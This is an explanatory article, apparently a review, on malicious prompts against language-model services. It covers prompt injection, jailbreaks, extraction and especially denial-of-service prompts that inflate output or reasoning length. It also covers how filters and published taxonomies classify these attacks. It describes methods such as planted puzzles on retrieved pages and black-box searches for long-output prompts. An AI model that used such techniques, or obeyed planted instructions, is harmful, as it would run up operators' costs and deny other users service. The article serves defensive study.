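# Denial-of-service and other malicious prompts beyond injection, and how filters define "malicious"

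## What a prompt filter decides, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time. Companies run these models behind chat assistants, search tools and customer-service desks. The text a model receives is its prompt, and anyone who can add text to the prompt has some influence over what the model does. Operators therefore often add a filter, a classifier that scores a prompt, or a document the model is about to use, before the model acts on it. The filter is usually much smaller than the main model, and many vendors call it a guardrail.

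Many filters label each input as either malicious or benign. The best-known kind of malicious input is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in a web page or an e-mail and the model follows them. But people also ask models directly for prohibited help, persuade them to break their rules, extract secrets from them, or give them so much work that other users have to wait. These inputs differ in who writes them, what harm they cause, and which part of a service might detect them.

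### The path of one request

When a customer asks an online shop's assistant whether a kettle's warranty covers a cracked lid, the question usually reaches a gateway first. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that PayPal runs for its own developers and applications, which handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The gateway authenticates the caller, reads the requested model's name from the message, checks that the caller may use that model, fetches the credential for the model's vendor, and applies rate and spend limits. The number of tokens a request used is available only when the response ends, so the gateway records the spending then. The budget can therefore block the next request but not the one that exceeded it.

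Rate limits work on similar quantities. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and a caller who exceeds any of them gets an error. None of these counts depends on what the text means. In *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) point out that a jailbreak travels in a well-formed web request from an ordinary address, so network controls have nothing unusual to detect. They work for a security vendor and are arguing for a new product category, but they are clearly right about this. PayPal's gateway does inspect content for some uses. Pattern rules and a detection model look for personal and payment data, and can block the request or mask the data before it leaves the company. These checks protect the sender's own sensitive data and don't look for hostile intent.

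An input filter works on the text of the prompt, and the amount it can process at once varies. Meta's small open classifier, Prompt-Guard-86M, takes 512 tokens at a time, so an operator has to split longer inputs. A filter that scores each message alone also lacks the earlier conversation. Some attacks spread over several turns that each look innocent, so Vendrell Farreny and colleagues give the conversation history a separate layer. Input filters run before the model answers, so they can at best roughly estimate how long the answer will be.

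The model often receives more than the customer typed. *Stream2LLM* (Bachkaniwala, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical retrieval system, in which the service fetches relevant documents and joins them to the query, and the model reads the whole as one input. The shop's assistant might get the warranty page and a dozen customer reviews along with the question about the lid. A filter that checks only the question never processes the reviews. Tools also add text. When the model calls a web search or a calculator, the service runs it and adds the result to the context for the next round. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* gives a default limit of 10 rounds for tools that run on Anthropic's servers. The request then pauses, but the caller can resume it by sending the paused response back.

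An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the customer. The guard around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, is a proxy that screens inputs and outputs independently. Checking an output independently can leave the filter without the context it needs to judge the answer. In the experiments of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the output check received only the model's answer, without the user's prompt. Without the prompt, a filter can't tell whether a sentence such as "yes, mix them in equal parts" is about pancake batter or cleaning chemicals.

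Output filters can also stop an answer while the model is still writing it, like the classifiers described in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal before any output costs the caller nothing and does not count against rate limits, but after a refusal mid-answer, the caller pays for the input and the output already produced. The main model may also decline by itself. The calling program receives a "refusal" in both cases, and Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* tells developers to check a separate category field to find out which classifier blocked the request.

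### How a language model spends computation

A model serves a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In the second, decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. *SLIM* (2026), a performance model for serving systems, describes decoding as ending when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a preset maximum length. Other events, such as a tool call or a full context window, can also end it, but the end-of-sequence token and the maximum length matter most here. Because the model generates the end-of-sequence token itself, anyone who can influence what it writes can influence when it stops. If it doesn't stop by itself, the maximum length is the remaining limit.

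Reasoning models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through the problem before writing the visible answer. These tokens require computation like any other output. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a request may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. The guide's sample response has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens that the user never sees. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output. Developers can cap the combined number of reasoning and answer tokens, but a request that reaches the cap too early returns nothing visible and still costs money. OpenAI therefore recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at the start.

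Computation is only part of what a request occupies. To avoid redoing its work at every step, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in the context at each of its layers. This store is the KV cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size as

2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens held and b the bytes per number. A model of the 70-billion-parameter class with 80 layers, 8 heads, a length of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 320 KiB for every token. That comes to about 10 GiB for a request of 32,000 tokens and 40 GiB for one of 128,000. A hundred simultaneous requests of the smaller size approach 1 TiB, when a widely used data-centre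 chip, Nvidia's H100, holds about 80 GiB. Smaller models need less, though still a lot: Bachkaniwala and colleagues calculate 4 GB for a 32,000-token request to an 8-billion-parameter model.

Requests on the same machine share this memory. When it runs out, the serving system has to interrupt a request and either discard its cache and recompute it later, or move the cache to slower memory and back. So a request that grows very long can delay other users' short ones.

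Cache reads grow faster than the length of the answer, because each decoding step reads the whole cache accumulated so far. Li and colleagues add up the reads for a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens as TS + T(T − 1)/2. With a 100-token prompt, an answer of 100 tokens needs 14,950 reads, while an answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 51 million, some 3,400 times as many. Total work grows more slowly than this, because every step also includes a fixed amount of work regardless of context length. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on speed and energy use, treats the work of generation as roughly linear in the number of tokens generated. Even by that estimate, one short question can take a hundred times as much work to answer as another of the same length.

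### Five kinds of hostile input

The kettle shop can supply a harmless example of each.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions placed in data the model reads, so that it follows someone other than its developer or user | A product review contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend this kettle above all others |
| Jailbreak | A prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training or its developer's rules | A customer tells the assistant, which may discuss only kitchen goods, to play a character without rules and write a poem about football |
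| Harmful request | A plain request for prohibited help, with no attempt at trickery | A customer asks for a fake receipt to support a refund claim |
| Extraction prompt | A prompt meant to draw out hidden instructions, training data or the model's own capabilities | A customer asks the assistant to repeat the instructions the shop gave it |
| Denial-of-service prompt | An input meant to make a service slow, costly or unavailable, whatever its text says | Someone asks for every whole number up to a million, written out in words |

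The five classes are defined by different criteria, so one text can belong to several. Prompt injection is defined by the route the text takes, and the person typing is often its victim. A jailbreak is a technique used by the person typing, who is the attacker. An extraction prompt is defined by what its writer wants to obtain, and a denial-of-service prompt by its intended effect on the service. For example, a review that tells the assistant to count to a million is both an injection and a denial-of-service prompt. Meta's example for its "jailbreak" label asks the model to show its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), so it is also an extraction prompt.

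The denial-of-service prompt fits the path described above least well. Ordinary network denial of service relies on volume, with floods of requests or oversized messages, and rate limits deal with much of it. Gu and colleagues stress that an attack on a model can instead rely on the amount of work each request causes. A single well-formed input of ordinary size may pass the limits on request rate and message size, and its wording may be innocent. They compare it to older attacks on software in which a short, carefully chosen input triggers an algorithm's slowest case. The attack harms availability, which means that legitimate users can get an answer in reasonable time and at a sustainable cost. An attacker can also harm availability without slowing the service, by causing a filter to reject legitimate users even while the machines are idle.

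### From a score to a decision

A filter's raw output is a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an action. The simplest gate in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* blocks any prompt that scores 0.50 or more. A tiered version blocks at 0.90, passes prompts below 0.30 to the model, and checks the model's answer to any prompt that scores in between. The target model answered 774 prompts and refused 196. Only 79 of the answered prompts scored in the middle band, so the second check would have run rarely.

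Four terms describe how well such a decision works. Recall is the share of malicious inputs that the filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both and lowers neither, so an operator who wants to catch more malicious inputs generally has to accept more false positives. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. The F1 score, which many papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

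Precision can mislead because it depends on the traffic as much as on the filter. In an illustrative case, a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter has 97.5% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,965 | 989,035 | 1,000,000 |

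Only 975 of the 10,965 alarms are real, or about 9%. Better recall would hardly help, because even a filter that caught all 1,000 attacks would have a precision of 9.1%. Precision here depends mainly on the false-positive rate, which would have to fall to about 0.1% before half the alarms were real. Staff would need about 365 hours to review one day's alarms at two minutes each. If the service blocked flagged prompts automatically instead, it would reject almost 10,000 legitimate prompts a day.

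Measured filters can perform much worse than this one. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) combined several small classifiers, setting each one's threshold to maximise F1 on held-back data, and tested the ensemble on datasets not used for training or calibration. The ensemble missed 34.2% of the malicious prompts and flagged 30.7% of the safe ones. Its F1 score was 0.757, higher than most of the alternatives tested. If all three figures describe one pooled test set, precision was about 89% and roughly four in five prompts were malicious. In the service above, where one prompt in a thousand is malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.2%.

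Hassan and colleagues count plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections as malicious, and mention leaked system prompts among the harms. None of these three types covers a prompt whose only fault is the amount of computation it uses. A wider label would not obviously be better, because the right response differs by case. The shop can drop a suspicious review and still answer the question about the lid, but dropping the customer's own message would mean turning the customer away. For the request for a million numbers, a limit on the length of the answer might be enough. A filter with one label and one threshold gives the shop no way to tell these cases apart.

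## How published taxonomies divide malicious prompts

More labels would let the shop respond differently to different attacks, but only if the people who use the labels agree on what they mean. Published taxonomies sort attacks by different criteria, and some mix several criteria in one list.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how to remove limescale from a kettle. The assistant finds a page about descaling online. The page's author has added a long logic puzzle and instructed AI models to solve it before answering. The assistant uses thousands of reasoning tokens on the puzzle, then gives the customer correct advice about vinegar.

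This attack can be sorted in four ways. The attacker's goal is to run up the shop's costs or slow its service. The technique (how the text works on the model) is to present extra work as a step in the task. The delivery channel is a retrieved page, and the customer did nothing wrong. The harmed property is availability. Goal and harmed property are separate categories because an attacker can pursue the same goal by harming different properties. A rival who wants the assistant to look useless could make it slow, which harms availability, or make it wrong, which harms integrity (the property that a system does its intended job).

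### Technique and intent

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) classifies each attack twice, by how the text works and by the harm the attacker intends.

One published taxonomy sorts attack techniques into five levels taken from linguistics. An orthographic attack changes the script or encoding, for example by swapping letters for digits, so that a content filter won't recognise the words. A lexical attack depends on particular words or strings. A morpho-syntactic attack typically gives the model an unfinished sentence to complete. A semantic attack explicitly tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or supplies misleading examples of the task. A pragmatic attack uses role play, persuasion or a cover story. One prompt can combine several of these techniques.

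The intended harms fall into three groups. Information leakage includes prompt leaking, in which the attacker obtains the developer's hidden instructions. Misaligned content generation covers hateful text, fake text and help with causing harm. In performance degradation, the attacker only wants the system to fail at its task. Its common subtypes are denial of service and goal hijacking, where the model prints a phrase of the attacker's choosing instead of doing its job. Rao and colleagues treat technique and intent as independent, because an attacker can use one technique for different harms or choose among several techniques for the same harm. An encoding trick, for example, could hide a request for the developer's instructions or for an insult.

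Their definition of a jailbreak is very broad, covering any malicious text that someone supplies to make a model depart from its developer's intentions. In one of their examples, a user asks an English-to-Spanish translation application, in English, to translate "Hello" into Hindi. The correct response is to translate the whole request into Spanish. A model that replies in Hindi counts as jailbroken, even though the reply is harmless and a safety filter would have little reason to block the request.

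Denial of service, by contrast, means only that the model outputs little or no text. The example is a command to ignore earlier instructions and not reply to anything that follows. This attack probably lowers the operator's computing bill, since a model that stops at once runs very few decoding steps, but the name is reasonable because the user gets no service. A monitor that looks for unusually long outputs would miss the attack. A text filter might do better, because the command's wording resembles that of many other attacks.

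Rao and colleagues also separate an attack's intent from its effect. An attack can fail, succeed as intended, or succeed in some other way. For example, an attempt to extract the hidden prompt might leave the model silent, which is information leakage by intent and denial of service by effect. An input filter runs before the model, so it can classify prompts only by intent. A team that labels its training data from logs of what went wrong labels effects instead.

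### The harmed property

For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin with the property that the attacker wants to violate. They give four objectives for attacks on generative AI:

- Availability breakdown: disrupting other users' timely and consistent access to the system.
- Integrity violation: making the system perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker.
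- Privacy compromise: gaining access to restricted information, such as training data, the model's weights or the documents it can retrieve.
- Misuse enablement: getting round the technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's use.

Availability in this sense covers both failing to respond and responding slowly. The scheme also separates two attacks that Rao and colleagues group together as performance degradation. A translator that prints the attacker's phrase is still responding promptly, so goal hijacking counts as an integrity violation rather than an availability breakdown.

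Vassilev and colleagues then record what the attacker must control. Someone with query access can type an attack directly, while indirect prompt injection requires control over something the model will read, such as a web page. Several attack classes appear under more than one objective because one technique can serve several goals, and the index lists prompt injection under all four. In this scheme, injection is therefore one way an attacker can cause an availability breakdown, rather than an alternative to denial of service.

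Vassilev and colleagues' report is less clear about where attacks that increase computation belong. Its index lists "energy-latency" attacks, which make a model use more energy or time, only under predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. Yet its diagram of attacks on generative AI includes "increased computation" among the availability attacks. The report's web page notes an error on that page of the index, so the omission from generative AI may be accidental.

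Plain harmful requests also fit awkwardly, because misuse enablement requires the attacker to circumvent a restriction, and a customer who simply asks for a fake receipt hasn't circumvented anything. Filters that sort requests by subject, such as violence or fraud, handle this case more easily.

### Cost as a harm of its own

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. Many entries describe weaknesses the developer failed to control more than they describe the attacker's actions. The entry on resource use has changed with each edition.

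OWASP's *LLM04* was titled "Model Denial of Service" in the first edition. It covered interactions that consume an exceptional amount of resources, degrade the service for everyone and may leave the operator with a large bill. Most of its scenarios involved floods of requests or very long inputs, but one was an indirect injection, in which a tool answering a harmless query reads text on a web page that causes it to request many more pages. Another, an incident at the software company Sourcegraph, required no hostile prompt because the attacker used a leaked administrator token to change the rate limits. Model theft had a separate entry.

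OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* replaced and widened this entry in the second edition. It adds the term "denial of wallet" for attacks that exploit pay-per-use pricing to run up an unsustainable bill. It also covers copying a model through its ordinary interface. An attacker can collect enough answers to imitate part of the model, or use them to train another.

OWASP groups these attacks together because they all need an application that allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". The grouping is partly useful, since rate limits, quotas and logs can counter both exhaustion and copying. But OWASP's remedies also include timeouts and watermarked outputs, which address different problems. Someone who copies a model with thousands of short questions might never reach a timeout, and a watermark does nothing for an overloaded server. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the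 property they harm, so they put model extraction under privacy.

OWASP's 2025 list splits extraction prompts across three categories. Extracting personal data falls under Sensitive Information Disclosure, extracting the developer's instructions under System Prompt Leakage, and copying the model under Unbounded Consumption. Rao and colleagues classify extracting either hidden instructions or private data as information leakage.

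OWASP (2026) dates the third edition August 3, 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary that quotes the new edition, reports that Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. The entry now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves. Because reasoning models and connected tools increase the damage a single input can do, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and OWASP asks for spending caps and controls that count tokens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry still covers model cloning.

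The higher rank is weak evidence that resource attacks have become more common. Invicti reports that practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking's weight. The rest comes from a collection of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but the incident counts alone would have dropped it from the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against injection, so that fewer successful exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that attackers succeed with something easier, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

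MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has separate entries for cost attacks and denial of service in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques against AI systems. The *Cost Harvesting* entry covers attacks that push a service beyond its normal operation to increase the victim's costs. This differs from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computers for their own purposes. Cost harvesting is less clearly separate from denial of service, because MITRE also lists slow responses and unavailability among its possible results.

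MITRE's entry has three variants. *Excessive Queries* covers large numbers of otherwise normal requests. *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers fewer requests that each require heavy computation, such as those for extremely long outputs or complex reasoning. MITRE warns that these may be harder to detect than a large volume of ordinary requests. *Agentic Resource Consumption* involves adversarial prompts that someone introduces into the model's context. The first two variants differ in the number and complexity of requests, while the third is defined at least partly by how the prompt reaches the model. A single resource-intensive prompt on a web page could therefore fit both the second and third variants.

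### Delivery channels and the variety within one class

Gu and colleagues avoid this overlap in their survey of latency attacks by separating the bottleneck, which is the stage whose work the attacker inflates, from the delivery channel. For example, a model may generate too many tokens because of a crafted prompt, a poisoned document collection, tampering with its training data or a few altered bits in its weights. They organise the survey by bottleneck because the computational effect and the class of controls that can limit it are the same in each case. The channel still matters to anyone who relies on a filter, because a filter can check a prompt or a document but not altered bits.

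Another approach is to classify attacks within a single channel. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect prompt injection, using nine dimensions with two categories each.

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | The whole attack is in one payload, or spread over several |
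| Presentation visibility | The user can see the injected text, or it is hidden |
| Instruction interpretability | A reader understands it directly, or must first decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It applies at once, or only if a stated condition holds |
| Agent state modification | It leaves the assistant's stored state alone, or changes it for later tasks |
| Topic relation | It is unrelated to the user's topic, or related to it |
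| Intended effect | It changes which actions the assistant takes, or only their content |
| Original-task completion | It disrupts the user's task, or preserves it |

A dimension qualified only if the others could not fully express it and if it affected which defences work. For instance, a defence that limits the influence of untrusted text may stop an e-mail from triggering a payment. But if the e-mail instead gets a rule into the assistant's long-term memory, the rule can return in a later session as trusted guidance. The nine binary choices give 512 combinations, and Chang and colleagues constructed an example of each. The dimensions are still somewhat related. For example, an attacker who makes the payload wait for a request on a chosen subject also makes it on-topic.

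The text of an attack is often not enough to assign these labels. For example, a document may contain the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The assistant should treat this sentence as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that receives only the document can't distinguish these cases.

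Two of the real attacks that Chang and colleagues classify both use visible, plainly worded text from an untrusted source, but they differ on four of the nine dimensions. In one, a public issue on the code-hosting site GitHub leads an assistant to publish information from private repositories. In the other, a document about Albert Einstein gets a malicious instruction into the memory of Microsoft's Copilot after the user says whether the summary was helpful.

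Test sets capture less of this variety. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on visible, plainly worded attacks that use a single payload, depend on no condition and make no lasting change to the assistant. Together, the benchmarks still leave about 19 of the 144 pairwise combinations of categories (13%) untested. The number of samples is a poor guide to coverage. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, has 208,095 attack samples but only four scenarios. But Chang and colleagues labelled those scenarios rather than the individual messages, so they may have missed some variety in wording and encoding.

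None of the nine dimensions records how much computation an attack causes.

### One planted puzzle under each scheme

The page on descaling receives a different description from each taxonomy.

| Scheme | Classification of the planted puzzle |
|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Semantic or pragmatic technique; no intent fits well |
| OWASP | Both Prompt Injection and Unbounded Consumption |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability breakdown, by means of indirect prompt injection |
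| MITRE | Cost Harvesting, if the attacker wants to raise the bill |
| Gu and colleagues | Bottleneck: output and reasoning length; channel: retrieved or tool content |
| Chang and colleagues | Untrusted source, single payload, off-topic, task-preserving; intended effect unclear |

Gu and colleagues themselves classify an attack of this kind, OverThink, under retrieved or tool content. The other rows apply the published definitions to the example, and some of those definitions don't fit it well.

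Rao and colleagues' scheme doesn't fit this attack well because the customer still gets correct advice. The assistant has responded without leaking anything, writing anything harmful or switching to the attacker's goal in its answer. Judged by the assistant's output, the attack has failed, although the shop has paid for thousands of extra tokens. But if the puzzle uses up the token limit before the answer begins, the customer receives nothing, and the same page causes denial of service in Rao and colleagues' sense too.

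Chang and colleagues' dimension of intended effect has a similar gap. It covers changes to the assistant's actions and changes to the content of those actions or of the response, so it has no category for extra reasoning that leaves both the actions and the answer the same. Their label for task completion depends on what the page's author wanted. An author who wants to waste money unnoticed would preserve the task, while one who wants the assistant to time out would disrupt it.

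This page is a denial-of-service attack, but its channel also makes it an injection, so a collection of "malicious prompts other than injection" must either leave out a denial-of-service attack or include an injection. If a customer typed the same puzzle into the chat, it could cause just as much computation, but it would no longer be an injection in the narrow sense, because the instructions would come from the user. OWASP's definition is broader and covers any case in which a user's prompt alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, so a typed puzzle that ties up a shop assistant might well qualify.

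## Prompts that exhaust computation by lengthening the answer or the reasoning

Whether a logic puzzle arrives through the shop's chat or on a retrieved page, most of its cost depends on how much text the model generates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, treat that amount as the smallest of three quantities:

L_gen = min(L_cap, K − L_in, L_stop)

L_cap is the limit the operator sets on output. K is the context window, the largest number of tokens the model's design lets it handle at once, and L_in is the length of the prompt. L_stop is the length at which the model would end its answer on its own. It depends on the content of the prompt, and most of the attacks below work by raising it.

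For an ordinary question, L_stop is usually far below the other two limits. The answer about the cracked lid might take 400 tokens on a service that allows 32,768, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

Flooding a network takes many requests, because each uses only a little bandwidth or one entry in a table of connections. An attacker who lengthens a model's answers may need only a few requests a minute. But users sometimes need a long answer, so an operator can't treat length itself as a fault.

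### Measuring an attack against ordinary use

Gu and colleagues compare an attack with ordinary use through an amplification factor:

AF = M(attack input) / median of M over matched benign inputs

M can be any measure of resource use, such as tokens generated, response time or energy. If comparable benign questions to the shop's assistant produce a median of 400 tokens and an attack prompt produces 16,000, the factor for tokens is 40. If the attacker made the prompt by altering a specific benign prompt, the original prompt's value of M replaces the median.

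The benign inputs must run on the same model, settings and hardware as the attack, with the same batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also resemble the attack in task and length. An ordinary customer can also cause a lot of work by pasting in a whole manual, sending a thousand questions or asking a very hard one. Matching aims to exclude these cases, so that the factor measures only the extra work that an ordinary-sized prompt causes inside the model. Researchers must not select the benign inputs by output length or response time, since the attack changes those quantities. The factor can also be misleading when the benign median is tiny, because an attack that lengthens an answer from 2 tokens to 100 has a factor of 50 but adds very little computation.

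Gu and colleagues warn that readers can't compare the factors reported in the literature. Some researchers count tokens, others measure energy or time, and each team uses its own benign reference and its own threshold for success. Even for a single attack, the factor depends on the measure. DrainCode, an attack on code-writing assistants that look up documents, increased output length by a factor of 3 to 10, but response time by a factor of only 1.85 and energy use by 1.49.

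Factors also shrink when the model is only one part of a service. If a stage takes a share f of the normal response time and an attack multiplies that stage's time by A, the whole response takes

1 + f(A − 1)

times as long, provided the stages run one after another. Suppose generating text takes 60% of the shop's response time and finding documents takes the rest. A tenfold slowdown in generation then makes the whole response 6.4 times slower.

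Most studies report only the resources the victim uses. Gu and colleagues would also like to see the resources the attacker uses, including the one-time work of designing the prompt and the attempts that failed.

### Sponge examples and the first attacks on translation

In 2020, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible, whether or not its answer is wrong. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, and a sponge example leaves few zeros to skip. In language models, a sponge example can also increase the number of tokens the model has to process.

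According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples increased resource use about 30 times on language models and less on image models. One translation system's response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. A later team could not reproduce the original findings, so these results deserve some caution. Attacks that stop hardware from saving energy by skipping zeros also matter less on ordinary graphics processors, which generally don't skip zeros automatically.

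Later attacks on translation focused on lengthening the output. NMTSloth changes a single character or token in a sentence to delay the model's end-of-sequence token. Across three public translation systems, this raised response time on an ordinary processor by 85% to 3,153%. By default, 1,370 of the 1,455 public translation models that NMTSloth's developers examined allowed outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

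### Keeping the model from stopping

Engorgio is a method for finding prompts that keep the probability of the end-of-sequence token, which ends a language model's output, low at each step. The attacker needs full access to the model's internals to calculate how each change to the prompt affects that probability. Gu and colleagues report that on open-source models the prompts made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times longer, typically reaching over 90% of the configured length limit. Finding one prompt for LLaMA-7B, a small open model, took about 165 seconds on one H100 chip, and the attacker could then reuse it.

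Prompts made on one model work less well on others. Those made on a base model lengthened the outputs of its fine-tuned descendants by only about 1.5 to 2.5 times. Liu and colleagues sent three sets of Engorgio prompts to ten models without using the models' internals. The average outputs were 731, 282 and 294 tokens, all shorter than the 1,158 tokens that simple factual questions produced on the same models. The 731 came mostly from one model, whose answers varied wildly between runs. These results suggest that Engorgio poses little threat to a service whose model the attacker can't inspect, though they don't refute the original result, which assumed access to the internals.

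Prompts that delay the end-of-sequence token also have less influence over it as the output grows. LoopLLM avoids this by getting the model to repeat itself. Once the model is in a loop, another repetition is by far the most likely continuation, so the end-of-sequence token is unlikely to appear. Gu and colleagues report that LoopLLM's outputs reached over 90% of the length limit, against about 20% for methods that delay the end-of-sequence token. Tuning prompts on several models together also improved transfer to commercial models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by roughly 40%.

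The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with the 90% reported for Engorgio itself. The two tests may have used different models or limits, and 90% of a short limit is easier to reach than 90% of a long one.

### When the limit determines the result

If an attack reliably runs to the limit, its factor is the limit divided by the length of a benign answer. For a benign answer of 400 tokens, a limit of 4,096 gives a factor of about 10 and a limit of 32,768 gives about 82, even if the prompt and the model are the same. Gu and colleagues therefore interpret such factors as measures of the service's configuration as much as of the attack.

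The result is still useful to an operator, who learns that the attacker can use the full token limit. But if researchers test two attacks under different limits and both attacks reach them, nobody can tell which is stronger. The limit also hides where the model would have stopped on its own, so a test capped at 4,096 tokens can't distinguish a prompt that would produce 5,000 tokens from one that would never let the model finish.

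### Large tasks and blind search

An attacker who can only send prompts and read answers needs a different method, such as AutoDoS. It builds a large task as a tree, in which a main question branches into many parts, and expands the parts that the answer has to cover. This naturally leads to a long answer. Gu and colleagues report that AutoDoS increased a service's response time more than 250-fold.

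When Liu and colleagues tried it on their ten models, the prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and the outputs 11,585, about ten times as long as answers to simple factual questions. Outputs ranged from 2,682 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 to 32,285 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they were mostly long answers with very little reasoning. A 250-fold increase in response time and a tenfold increase in tokens may both be correct, since the teams used different set-ups and waiting times in a busy service can grow much faster than its workload.

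In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the search for prompts that keep a model writing. Their method sends 20-token candidate prompts to the model, records only the length of each answer, and moves towards the prompts that produced longer answers. They tested it on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2, and cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens.

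On four of the models, a search that used 10,000 tokens found a prompt that reached the limit. The others needed up to 100,000. At the prices Li and colleagues list, the search cost about $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompts generally produced longer answers than hard questions, hard questions with a request for more detail, and two older search methods, one based on sponge examples. But the sponge method did better on Llama 3.2 at very low search budgets.

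These comparisons don't give an amplification factor, because all four alternatives were also attempts to produce long answers. Reaching 4,096 tokens isn't necessarily abnormal either, since DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on a small set of benign puzzle questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. The search did help, since it beat the plain hard questions on the same model, but a higher token limit would have shown much better how long the answers could get.

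Prompts made for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers also transferred poorly to other Llama models, where they produced fewer than 800 tokens. They worked much better on models from other families that had learned from the same answers. Li and colleagues conclude that this later training on DeepSeek-R1's answers probably introduces the weakness. An attacker would often have to repeat the search for each new model, though that is a small obstacle at these prices.

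### Inducing long reasoning

With a reasoning model, an attacker can also lengthen the reasoning that comes before the visible answer. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. The puzzles involve features such as nested logic and conflicting conditions but read like ordinary brain-teasers.

This training needs a score for each puzzle, based on how long a victim model reasons about it. Measuring that length directly gets slower as the puzzles improve. In one test the wait rose from 23 to 191 seconds per puzzle. Liu and colleagues instead trained a predictor that estimates the length in about 0.2 milliseconds, using the internal state of a local model that has read the puzzle but not started to answer. Leaving out answers that hit a limit of 16,384 tokens, the estimates had a correlation with the true length of 0.75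 on the puzzles used to train the predictor and about 0.56 on new ones. The estimates are far from exact, but the training mainly depends on identifying which of two puzzles is likely to take longer, and the predictor did this correctly about 71% of the time on new puzzles.

The attacker needs access only to the local model's internals. The ten target models received the finished prompts as ordinary input. Seven were open models with an output limit of 32,768 tokens, and three were commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) with a limit of 64,000. Two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, don't produce separate reasoning.

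Of the two benign sets, SimpleQA (short factual questions) produced an average of 1,158 tokens and SimpleBench (puzzle questions) produced 4,267. The table gives results for some of the other prompts, including problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the OverThink attack, which the next part explains.

| Prompts | Average output tokens | Compared with SimpleQA | Output tokens per input token |
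|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems | 11,926 | 10.3 times | 96.6 |
| AutoDoS | 11,585 | 10.0 times | 2.2 |
| OverThink | 7,928 | 6.8 times | 5.9 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 128 tokens | 17,096 | 14.8 times | 286.7 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 256 tokens | 18,759 | 16.2 times | 103.7 |
| ReasoningBomb, up to 512 tokens | 17,570 | 15.2 times | 46.8 |

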